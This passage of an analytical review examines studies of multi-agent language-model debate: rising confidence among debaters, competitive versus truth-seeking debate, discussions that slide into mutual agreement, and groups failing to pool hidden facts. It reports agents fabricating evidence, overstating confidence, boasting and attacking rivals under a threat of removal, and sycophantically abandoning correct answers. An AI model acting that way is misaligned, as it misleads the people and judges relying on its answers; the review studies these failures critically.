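In the third design, the researchers told each debater that it faced an identical copy and so had, by definition, "exactly a 50% chance of winning". The opening estimates averaged exactly 50%, partly by luck. Only o3-mini said 50% every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36% and GPT-4o-mini 57%. The overall average then rose to 57.1%, mostly after the rebuttal, and the last increase was small enough to be chance. The estimates also became less spread out, so some of the rise may come from models that had started too low moving back towards the middle.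 Even so, the final average was too high, since the debaters had been told that their chance was 50%.

If the debaters were showing off, they should give higher estimates in public than in private. The public estimates were about the same as the private ones, which seems to count against this explanation. However, the instructions printed for the public design include the sentence about a 50% chance, while the results table lists that design as lacking it. If the debaters did read the sentence, making the estimates public cancelled its effect, which would instead suggest that they were showing off.

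The wording of the debate templates may also explain the rising confidence. The rebuttal template had a section headed "Why We Win", and the final-speech template called for an explanation of why any lost points did not undermine the case. Each debater estimated its chance of winning right after writing this, before it could read the reply. A model that has just explained at length why it is winning will probably predict that it wins. Prasad and Nguyen's own remedy supports this explanation. When they asked debaters to also consider why the opponent could win, average confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%. Falsely telling debaters that the other copy was a highly skilled opponent reduced the rise from 11.1 points to 6.7.

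These estimates are about who will win, not whether the motion is true, so they do not show that an agent became convinced of the side it was given. College debaters in an earlier study similarly put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did. But a debater that expects to win has little reason to concede a point, and joint inquiry depends on such concessions. Every version of the experiment had a winner, so the study can't show whether confidence would also rise among agents working on a question together.

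### Instructions to seek the truth

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, varied the aim of the debate but kept the question the same. Two debaters and a judge had to decide whether a GPT-4 answer contained an error. In competitive debates, each debater defended an assigned verdict and tried to convince the judge. In consensus-seeking debates, the agents revised their answers towards agreement. In truth-seeking debates, the debaters still defended assigned verdicts, but their instructions described the task as "collaborative truth-seeking". They had to accept the other side's valid points, support their claims with quotations that a program checked, and name a weakness in their own argument.

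The main score is F2, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged answers that really contain an error) with recall *R* (the share of errors that were flagged):

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

The formula gives more weight to recall, on the view that missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over ten runs and three kinds of task. The first model in each pair also served as judge.

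| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Truth-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate did much worse than the better model alone. Truth-seeking debate beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points, but beat consensus-seeking debate by less than three. So most of the improvement came with removing the contest, whether the agents then sought truth or consensus.

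But F2 exaggerates the difference. About 62% of GPT-4's answers contained an error, so a judge that flagged every answer without reading it would score about 89, more than any debate in the table. The next table shows the number of verdicts of each kind, calculated using the F1 scores that Chen and colleagues also publish, which weight precision and recall equally. It covers two tasks from a separate single run. In one, GPT-4 had written maths problems to order, and in the other it had judged whether questions were answerable. Each task had 140 answers, of which 87 contained an error and 53 were sound.

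| Debaters and task | Aim | Errors caught (of 87) | Sound answers wrongly flagged (of 53) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, maths | Win | 56 | 28 | 58% |
| | Seek the truth | 87 | 48 | 66% |
| The same pair, answerability | Win | 32 | 12 | 52% |
| | Seek the truth | 78 | 42 | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, maths | Win | 30 | 4 | 56% |
| | Seek the truth | 84 | 32 | 75% |
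| The same pair, answerability | Win | 10 | 10 | 38% |
| | Seek the truth | 63 | 28 | 63% |
| Flagging every answer | | 87 | 53 | 62% |

Truth-seeking debates led to more correct verdicts in all four comparisons, but in three of them the judge did little better than if it had flagged every answer as wrong. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama on the maths problems, it flagged 135 of 140 answers. For that pair, competitive debate mainly made the judge less likely to report an error and hardly affected its ability to tell good answers from bad. Competition did more harm with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. After competitive debates on answerability, the judge was right less than half the time.

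Competitive debates may have scored lower partly because they took place even when both debaters had first given the same answer, so one had to argue against its own view. Truth-seeking debates took place only when the two disagreed. When Chen and colleagues applied this rule to competitive debates, the scores improved but stayed below those of truth-seeking debates for every pair.

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, provides better evidence of harm because agents can't just flag everything. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 88.4% in competitive debates with four model calls per problem, 47.4% with eight and 56.4% with sixteen. Truth-seeking debates stayed at 90% to 91%, about what either model achieved alone. The competing agents had therefore argued themselves or the judge out of correct answers that one of them could have given without debate. In the error-detection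 transcripts, competitive debaters fabricated evidence and overstated their confidence more than the others, while consensus-seeking debaters mostly repeated each other. This suggests how competition lowered the GSM8K scores.

The paper also makes a theoretical argument about equilibria, states in which no debater can do better by changing only its own conduct. An ideal judge can always ignore the debate, so its error rate need never exceed the rate it would have with only the debaters' initial answers. But if each debater cares only about the verdict, there is always an equilibrium in which their messages carry no information about the truth, so in the worst case competitive debate adds nothing. The researchers rank competition last among the three kinds of debate, but this partly follows from their definitions, which assess competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and the other two by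 their best. Because the argument assumes an ideal judge, it also can't explain the results in the tables, where real judges did worse after listening than a single model did alone.

### Did the instructions order the quarrel?

Chen and colleagues compare their competitive debates to Walton and Krabbe's persuasion dialogue and their truth-seeking debates to inquiry. The first comparison seems right, and it suggests that a debate with a winner needn't be eristic. The second is less exact, because agents that have to defend an assigned answer don't start from shared ignorance. The instructions for the truth-seeking debates describe fair persuasion, with each side ready to concede a point, and that may be all these discussions require.

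Ma and colleagues' agents come closer to quarrelling, but a strong objection is that their instructions ordered it. The agents learned before the first round that only one could win, so the dialogue was a contest from the start and boasting in it is not a dialectical shift. The comparison without a stated prize supports this objection. The same four models still boasted a little, but they almost never attacked one another. On the 0-to-4 scale, their aggressiveness averaged 0.06 on the research proposals, 0.08 on the search questions and 0.14 on the essays. Other debates without a winner even grow friendlier with time.

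The order to win doesn't explain everything the agents did. The instructions put the task first and did not call for insults or invented software, so an obedient agent could have tried to win by writing the most accurate proposal. Models also reacted differently to identical instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 boasted most and Claude Opus 4 was the most incendiary of the four, while GPT-5, ChatGPT-4o, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were fairly restrained in the groups of ten.

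The instruction to compete explains the kind of dialogue the agents were in. To show an inquiry turning into a quarrel, researchers would need agents that began by working on the task and attacked one another more as the rounds went on. The published behaviour scores can't show this because they are averages over whole debates. Only two measures track changes between rounds, straying from the topic and the reasons for votes, and the results for both have simpler explanations. On present evidence, these agents obeyed an instruction to compete, and some of them did so dishonestly.

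The instruction also combined a single winner, a zero-sum game, an unseen evaluator and the threat of removal. An engineer who writes only that the best answer will be used has included just the single winner, and it is unclear how much boasting that alone would cause. A useful variant would keep the threat but pick the survivor by lottery. Boasting could not help there, so agents that still boasted would be imitating how contestants talk.

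The models in the Hunger Game and confidence experiments all date from 2025 or earlier. Chen and colleagues include one newer model, Mistral Small 2603, whose version number suggests a March 2026 release, and competitive debates involving it went as badly as the rest. But it scored only 62.4 when working alone, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. In Ma and colleagues' group of ten, newer or more capable models were not clearly more restrained. GPT-5 was among the calmer debaters, but so was the older ChatGPT-4o, and the most competitive was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the public ranking from which the researchers chose the ten.

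## Long discussions that slide into agreement

Agents that argue opposite sides with no prize at stake tend to grow friendlier as the discussion goes on. By the end, each often endorses whatever the other writes, and it can be hard to find the argument that changed anyone's mind. Like a quarrel, this can keep a group from finding out who is right.

### Twenty turns of debate

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of agents hold 20-turn discussions on 20 controversial topics, such as zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. One agent supported the proposal and the other opposed it. Ko and Geiping told the agents they were in "a vibrant online discussion forum", asked them for well-reasoned opinions, and told each one that it "intrinsically" believed the view it had to defend. The agents did not have to win, agree or decide anything.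 Some pairs used the same model for both agents, and others used two different models. As a control, two copies of one model discussed each topic with no assigned sides. Most of the models were small, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano.

Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored every message. The agreement score runs from −1, when a message rejects the previous one, to 1, when it fully endorses it. The rebuttal score is the share of a message that opposes an earlier claim, and the elaboration score is the share that extends one.

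| Measure | First three turns | Last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (−1 to 1) | 0.279 | 0.688 |
| Rebuttal (0 to 1) | 0.157 | 0.061 |
| Elaboration (0 to 1) | 0.156 | 0.354 |
| Hedging (0 to 1) | 0.387 | 0.098 |
| Logic and evidence rather than feeling (−1 to 1) | 0.411 | −0.188 |

Agreement was above zero from the start, although most of these agents had opposite views to defend. More surprisingly, they endorsed each other with fewer and fewer qualifications, when agents that are giving way might be expected to sound tentative. Debaters who want to win also grow more certain as they go on, so certainty can rise both in contests and in discussions that slide into agreement.

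These averages pool all the conversations, so they can't show whether agents without assigned sides slid as far as the rest. The models also differed widely, as the early and late scores for six of them in the next table show. "Social content" is the share of a message made up of greetings, thanks or transitions that contain no argument.

| Model | Agreement | Social content | Flattery (0 to 1) |
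|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 → 0.85 | 2% → 51% | 0.35 → 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 → 0.80 | 3% → 43% | 0.34 → 0.54 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.80 → 0.90 | 2% → 31% | 0.40 → 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.12 → 0.53 | 2% → 27% | 0.35 → 0.17 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.15 → 0.84 | 1% → 23% | 0.35 → 0.54 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.12 → 0.36 | 3% → 11% | 0.35 → 0.15 |

All six models became more agreeable over time, but only three also became more flattering. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ended up thanking each other in nearly the same words turn after turn and hardly mentioned uniforms. Grok also agreed more, but it still spent about a sixth of its late messages on rebuttal.

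### Did the opinions move?

After every turn, each agent rated six statements about the topic, such as "I support tuition-free public college," from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). When different models debated, the ratings of Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift towards the neutral 3, whichever side they had been given. GPT sometimes came to favour a proposal it was supposed to oppose. Grok's ratings stayed strong throughout, even though its messages, like those of the other models, increasingly endorsed its partner's.

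However, the ratings are not independent of the tone, because each agent gave them with the whole conversation in view, including its own polite messages. A neutral rating may only match what the agent had just written. Ko and Geiping also asked how correct each statement was, without reference to the agent's own position, and got very similar results, but the agents could still see the same transcript.

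An agent can also agree more without changing its mind if the discussion moves to claims that nobody disputes. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite debating medical marijuana ended by repeatedly declaring that they agreed about regulation, evidence and patient safety, points that a supporter and an opponent of legalisation could both accept.

### How one model pulls another

To compare how discussions end, Ko and Geiping used a program that turns each message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Similar messages get similar embeddings. They subtracted the average embedding for each topic, so that a message about zoos and one about taxes could still count as close if they were written in the same manner. An agent's *endpoint* is the embedding of its last message. If a model talking to a copy of itself always has endpoints in the same region, whatever the topic, that region is something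 like an *attractor*, a state that a system settles into from many starting points.

Their basin separation score takes the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, and divides it by the average squared distance of the model's endpoints from their own centre. Scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and Geiping treat anything above 1 as a sign that the regions are separate, but the score can never fall below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points is the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. So

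score = 1 + (other model's spread + squared distance between centres) / own spread

Two models with the same endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models scored lower. Those scores are low partly because the models' nearest neighbour, Gemini 2.5 Flash, has unusually tightly bunched endpoints, so they don't mean that the models are indistinguishable. Other checks give better evidence. Grouping endpoints by model produces slightly tighter groups than grouping them at random (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). Repeated runs also ended in similar regions, and the models still drew apart when no model had a side to defend. Each model seems to have a recognisable late style, though these styles overlap a good deal.

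Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved toward its partner when two different models talked. They took the point where each model usually ends on a topic when talking with a copy of itself, drew a line from the model's point to its partner's, and measured how far along that line the model had moved. A score of 0 means it moved no closer to its partner's usual endpoint, and 1 means it moved all the way there. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27 on average, and GPT-4.1 nano most, at 0.67. Some movement would appear even if partners had no influence, because a model that happened to end far from the middle in one run would probably end nearer the middle in the next, and the middle is usually closer to the partner too. This effect can't explain the ranking, because Claude Haiku's endpoints are widely scattered and it still moved least. The case for calling GPT-4.1 nano "especially malleable"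 is weaker, since the published pairings match it with only one partner, GPT-4o mini.

Agents changed how their partners wrote. Claude Haiku comments a lot on the conversation itself, and its partners devoted about 15 percentage points more of their messages to such comments than they did with copies of themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini made their partners more flattering. Grok's partners wrote less social filler, and their agreement scores were 0.28 lower than with copies of themselves, a large change on this scale. How far a discussion slides into agreement therefore depends on who is in it, and one blunt participant may slow the slide.

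### Agents that cannot leave

Ko and Geiping recount an earlier and more extreme case, which Anthropic reported in 2025. When copies of its model Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other, over 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to exchanging symbols. One proposed explanation is amplification, in which each copy replies slightly more warmly than its partner did. If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, the twentieth would be about six times as warm as the first.

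Amplification fits the models whose flattery grew, but not Claude Haiku or Grok, whose flattery fell by half or more. Much of the rest may have a simpler explanation, which is that the agents had run out of things to write. They had reached what Walton calls the closing stage and began thanking each other, as people do before leaving a discussion, but they couldn't leave because the program kept asking for another message until turn 20.

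The wording of the late messages supports this. Vocabulary shrank over the turns, and for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models the overlap between one turn and the next levelled off at about 0.67 to 0.85, where 1 would mean identical text. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 ended up sending messages such as "Stillness shared" and "Here." An experimenter could test the explanation by giving the agents a way to end the discussion. If most of the praise disappeared, it would have been a way of saying goodbye in a discussion the agents could not end. If agents with opposite views still came to agree before they chose to stop, the fixed length could not be the reason for their agreement.

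### When agreeing costs the right answer

Agreeing too easily does little harm when two agents are discussing zoos on a forum, but the harm is clearer when a question has a right answer and the agent that has it gives way. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, using five-round debates between two or three agents running Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B. The questions came from MMLU Pro and from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

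GPT-5-mini scored sycophancy by comparing an agent's new answer with what the others had written in the previous round. A score of 0 means independent reasoning and 100 means "pure echo of others". Across the CommonsenseQA debates, agents with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of that correlation is built into the measure, because the score is meant to detect agents that change their answers to match the others, and an agent that gives up a correct answer in a two-agent debate has usually done that.

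Yao and colleagues also report a *disagreement collapse rate*, which is the share of questions that did not end with every agent right, among those on which the agents first disagreed and at least one was right. For two agents without a judge, it was 80% to 86% on CommonsenseQA. The word "collapse" is misleading because the rate also counts debates in which the agents kept disagreeing, so two agents that always kept their first answers would score 100%.

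The researchers varied sycophancy directly by writing eight versions of the agents' instructions. Despite its name, level 1, the "troublemaker", only tells the agent to put accuracy first, even if this means disagreeing. Level 8, the "peacemaker", tells the agent to please the others even at the expense of accuracy. The researchers then tried every combination of levels.

| CommonsenseQA, % correct | Worst mixture | No instruction about agreeing | Best mixture | Better model alone |
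|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen | 81.98 | 83.62 | 83.87 | 85.50 |
| Qwen and Llama | 78.95 | 81.00 | 82.06 | 85.50 |

The worst results came when the agents were highly sycophantic. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing yielding and resistant agents, reasoning that some agent must be willing to change its answer when another is right. Most of their best combinations were mixed in this way, including three-agent debates with one peacemaker and two troublemakers. The exception is the pair in the second row, Qwen and Llama, where two troublemakers did best.

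The advice rests on small differences. On a test of 1,221 questions, the best mixture of two Qwen agents got three more right than agents with no special instructions. With 45 mixtures to choose from, the best will beat the baseline by that much through luck alone. Both best mixtures also scored lower than Qwen did by itself. The evidence against having only peacemakers is better, though having only peacemakers lowered the score of two copies of Qwen by less than two points. Agents can only talk each other out of an answer when they disagree and one of them is right, and copies of one model mostly start with the same answer.

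The gap between the best and worst mixtures of temperaments was larger on MMLU Pro, at up to 5.9 points. Adding a third agent or a judge generally helped more than any change of temperament. On MMLU Pro, three copies of Qwen scored 72.1% and two copies with a judge scored 71.1%, compared with 66.6% for two copies alone. Instructing the judge to be more or less sycophantic made little difference.

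Sycophancy scores were lowest in the first round of debate and rose afterwards, and Yao and colleagues suggest stopping after two or three rounds. This resembles the slide on the forum, but the scores may also rise because agents run out of new arguments. By round five every argument has been made at least once, so an agent that honestly still agrees with one can do little except repeat it, and will look sycophantic.

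### Who speaks first

In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) found that the same model can be both stubborn and compliant. They took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts on which human commenters disagreed most. The agents had to blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information, and they had up to four rounds. Their instructions were to make the correct verdict their first priority and not to switch to an incorrect one just for the sake of consensus.

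When the agents replied simultaneously, GPT-4.1 revised its verdict on 3.1% of the posts when paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on 0.6% when paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude revised its verdict on 28.2% with GPT and 34.1% with Gemini, and Gemini revised its verdict on 41.2% with GPT and 33.3% with Claude. These rates understate how often Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts when they disagreed with their partner, because they include posts on which the two agents agreed at once. The next table excludes those posts for the two pairs that included GPT.

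| Pair | Posts with an initial disagreement | GPT revised | Partner revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 339 | 31 (9%) | 282 (83%) |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 464 | 6 (1%) | 412 (89%) |

Gemini did not always adopt GPT's verdict when it revised its own. It revised on 412 posts, but only 290 of the 464 disagreements ended in agreement, so on at least 122 posts Gemini changed its verdict and the two models still disagreed at the end.

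In other runs the agents spoke in turn, and GPT no longer held firm. When Claude spoke first, they agreed within the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they replied simultaneously and neither could see the other's answer, so GPT was evidently following Claude. When GPT spoke first, the figure fell to about 40%, so seeing GPT's answer seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree.

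Sachdeva and van Nuenen combined all the runs in a statistical model that separates an agent's tendency to repeat its own verdict from its tendency to adopt another agent's. Having given a verdict in the previous round multiplied the odds of repeating it by 8.3 for GPT, 4.5 for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini. Seeing another agent give a verdict earlier in the same round multiplied the odds of choosing it by 8.7 for GPT and 5.2 for Gemini, but by only 1.05 for Claude. GPT seems to keep whatever verdict it gave first, which is its own view if it answers alone and often its partner's if it answers second. An engineer who saw only one of these formats would misjudge how GPT behaves in general.

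It is harder to know whether Claude and Gemini were being sycophantic or reasonable, because these dilemmas have no official answers. Agents that changed their verdicts often adopted values their partner had mentioned, such as personal autonomy. The partner's argument may have convinced them, or they may have copied the verdict to be agreeable and justified it with the reasons their partner had already given.

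When the instructions made consensus as important as correctness, GPT revised its verdicts five times as often with Claude and eighteen times as often with Gemini, but agreement between Claude and GPT rose only from 90.6% to 93.8%. Some pairs swapped verdicts and so still disagreed, like the suggestible agents that kept exchanging numbers.

One printed discussion, in which the agents took turns, also resembles the case of the heater on the Moon. A man does not want to spend his house savings on a trip to Disneyland, and his girlfriend calls this a dealbreaker. Gemini blames the girlfriend, while Claude and GPT blame nobody. In the third round, Gemini decides that both are at fault, because the man could have looked harder for a middle ground. Claude welcomes this as a "move toward compromise" but then rejects it. Gemini had left its position for one that no other agent held, though it wasn't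 bargaining, because it had asked for nothing in return.

### A seventh kind of dialogue?

None of Walton and Krabbe's six types of dialogue describes two agents that praise each other and agree without giving reasons. Each type begins with something unsettled, but by the late turns on Ko and Geiping's forum, the agents have nothing left to settle. They aren't negotiating, because neither makes its agreement depend on the other's.

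Oddly, the quarrel is the closest of the six types to these exchanges. It is the only one whose shared goal, a provisional accommodation in the relationship, concerns the participants themselves. An agent that calls its partner's commitment inspiring is also writing about the partner instead of the topic. Linguists call talk that mainly maintains social contact *phatic*, and GPT-OSS-20B's label for messages without argument uses the word. One could add a type with good relations as the shared goal, which would make sense for people because much human conversation has no other purpose. But agents whose conversation ends at turn 20 have no relationship to maintain, so the new type would have the same problem as bargaining without interests.

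Unless we add a new type of dialogue, the slide into agreement does not count as a shift, because the agents' moves do not serve the goal of any other type. It is probably better to distinguish premature consensus from a failure to stop. Consensus is premature when an agent gives up a correct answer for no reason, and the remedy is to ask what changed its mind. If the agents only keep thanking each other after they have run out of arguments, they have failed to stop. This wastes messages but does little damage unless someone takes a friendly last message as evidence that the question has been settled.

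Asking for reasons may not be enough with a very agreeable partner. In a debate about banning phones, Claude Haiku asked whether the two agents had "actually stress-tested this consensus" or were merely reinforcing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite called the question "a critical metacognitive insight" and thanked Claude for raising it.

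## Groups that fail to pool what their members know

Agents sometimes agree too early because none of them mentions the fact that would have stopped them. Groups of language models are bad at hidden profiles, tasks in which the decisive facts start out private, such as Pappu and colleagues' student election. Most of the evidence suggests that agents leave facts out because they don't see why they matter or because nobody asks for them, rather than to gain a bargaining advantage.

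### Three signs against four

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced hidden profiles in 1985. Suppose the bridge committee must decide which bridge is failing, and every sign of damage counts equally. All three agents know of three signs of damage to the north bridge and one to the south bridge. Each agent also knows of one more sign of damage to the south bridge that the other two have not seen.

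| | Signs against the north bridge | Signs against the south bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Known to any one agent | 3 | 2 |
| Known to the three together | 3 | 4 |

Each agent alone picks the north bridge, which is wrong. If only one agent mentions its private sign, the other two then have three signs for each bridge, while the one that spoke still has three for the north and two for the south. Every private sign must be shared before all three agents can tell that the evidence favours the south bridge.

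Shared facts are more likely to come up here even if everyone is candid. Suppose each agent mentions any given fact it knows with probability 0.4. A shared fact goes unmentioned only if all three agents leave it out, so it comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A private fact has a 40% chance of coming up, and the chance that all three private facts do is 0.4³, or about 6%. The committee will usually discuss what everyone already knew and name the wrong bridge.

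### A benchmark of 65 tasks

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles. They wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 write 200 more. Of those 200, they kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one member's facts.

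In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. The facts about the river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and those about the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. An agent that knows only that the river is below the bridge has little reason to mention it, because that fact alone seems to favor West City.

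To check the design, Li and colleagues gave three of the tasks to 96 people in groups of four, and to GPT-4.1.

| Correct choices, % | Own facts, before discussion | Own facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

Discussion closed a little over half the gap between the first and last columns for people, and a little under a third for GPT-4.1. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people chatted freely for 15 minutes while the agents had to keep each message to one or two sentences.

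Across 15 models and all 65 tasks, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, rising from 21.7% before discussion to 67.1% after it, but it scored 98.1% alone with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.0% after discussion and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 39.4%. GPT-5 Nano did not improve with discussion. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than alone with all the facts, so a model that reasons well alone may still pool facts badly.

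GPT-4.1 agents did worse in larger groups, choosing correctly 51.4% of the time in groups of three but only 2.3% in groups of seven. The tasks, which GPT-4.1 wrote, were meant to require every private fact, so some decline is inevitable. If each fact has an 80% chance of being mentioned, all three will come up 51% of the time and all seven 21%. The groups of seven scored well below 21%, but they were tested on only five tasks.

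### Sharing facts or using them

Agents could fail at these tasks because they do not share their facts or because they cannot combine them. To find out which, Li and colleagues had the program attach everything each agent knew to its first message. On 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could evidently reason from the facts once they had them. Adding an agent that summarised what the agents disclosed in each round helped less, bringing GPT-4.1 to 24.1% and Gemini to 71.3%.

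The starting figures are puzzling because Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 55.0% on the full benchmark, so the improvement may look larger than it should. But the scores after forced disclosure are close to those of agents that had all the facts from the beginning, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the starting figures.

Instructions helped less than forced disclosure. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 36.7% when the researchers told the agents that their information differed, and 46.7% when told to share everything. The two-sentence limit on messages probably kept the second figure down, because an agent in the evacuation task holds eight facts, too many to fit comfortably in two sentences, and does not know which one is private.

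Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to consider what others may know but haven't yet mentioned. In examples that fit this conclusion, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other strong models wrote remarks such as "Your point about the dam is new to me", while weaker ones wrote "I agree—let's choose East Town" before the private facts had been shared. But even agents that knew they held different information failed most of the time, so they probably also had trouble telling which facts mattered, as with the river.

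Making one agent a dissenter did not reliably help either. When one of four GPT-4.1 agents was told to be adversarial, accuracy on the three tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. The same change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%, because its agents were already sharing facts well enough.

### Asking for the missing facts

A more direct remedy is to ask agents for facts. Li and colleagues had each agent spend two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's score on the 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%.

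Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, built a program that chooses what to ask for and whom to ask during the discussion. After each message, every agent reports its probability for each option. The program combines these estimates with scores for repetition and new evidence. In the early rounds, it treats agreement as premature if the group gives one option a probability above 70% and the last message scored below 0.3 for new evidence.

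The program then chooses one of four requests. It can ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, to explain a disagreement, to supply a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned, or to say more if it has said little. The first two requests go to the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's, and the last two go to the agent that has spoken least. Before sending the request, the program tries every possible request on a copy of the discussion. If its choice is worse than the best alternative by more than a set margin, it switches to that alternative.

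The table shows how often groups gave the right answer on HiddenBench. The last column shows results for the version that chooses requests by fixed rules, which did best on average.

| Model | Own facts, no discussion | Ordinary discussion | All facts, no discussion | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15.9% | 18.5% | 35.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.2% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 35.4% | 61.0% | 80.0% |
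| Mistral 24B | 7.2% | 46.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.7% | 43.1% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Average of 12 models | 8.7% | 26.7% | 69.9% | 83.0% |

Newer models don't necessarily avoid the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, solved nearly every task when it had all the facts but failed more than half of the tasks in ordinary discussion.

Much of the gain from Consilience may come simply from explicitly asking agents for facts that nobody has shared, which ordinary discussion never does. The fixed two-stage procedure of Li and colleagues also brought large gains. When Babu and colleagues removed one type of request at a time, accuracy fell most without the request to a quiet agent, and fell a good deal without the request for a new fact. Removing the request to explain a disagreement made little difference.

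The trial runs add little to accuracy, since the same rules averaged 82% without them for the same 12 models. Their statistical guarantee covers only the program's own score for the state of the discussion, not whether the answer is correct. The full version also seems to have run on fewer tasks than the others, because its printed scores all fit fractions with a denominator of 45, while the other scores fit a denominator of 195.

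On a second set of tasks, about planning group travel, the best version of Consilience raised average accuracy from 49.8% to 66.8%. Agents that had all the facts but did not talk scored only 36.6% on these tasks, so discussion must have helped in some way other than sharing facts.

### Facts that drop out between rounds

Even a fact that comes up may later drop out of the discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked facts through three rounds of discussion about 710 personal dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news issues. GPT-5 split the background of each issue into *atomic facts*, short statements that each give one checkable piece of information. It marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judged the issue. Human annotators agreed with these labels about 77% of the time but agreed only moderately with one another, so what counts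 as critical is partly a matter of opinion.

Each agent received some of the facts and a side to take, yes or no, on a question such as "Is the author wrong?" After every round, a language model listed the facts in the agents' new messages. The next table shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still included, in discussions where every agent read all the others' messages.

| Agents and topic | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
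|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, news | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1, dilemmas | 79.0% | 60.1% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3, news | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3, dilemmas | 92.9% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 3.5, news | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 3.5, dilemmas | 95.2% | 85.2% | 78.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, discussion "erases up to 72%" of critical facts. The 72% loss occurred when GPT-4.1 agents discussed news and each could read only what some of the others wrote. The other two models lost between 22% and 38%.

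"Erases" is also too strong, because the count covers only the latest round's messages. If an agent states a fact in the first round and doesn't repeat it in the third, the fact counts as lost, though every agent may still remember it. But discussion clearly leads agents to leave out more facts. GPT-4.1 agents that wrote three rounds about the news without reading one another's messages dropped only 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in full discussion.

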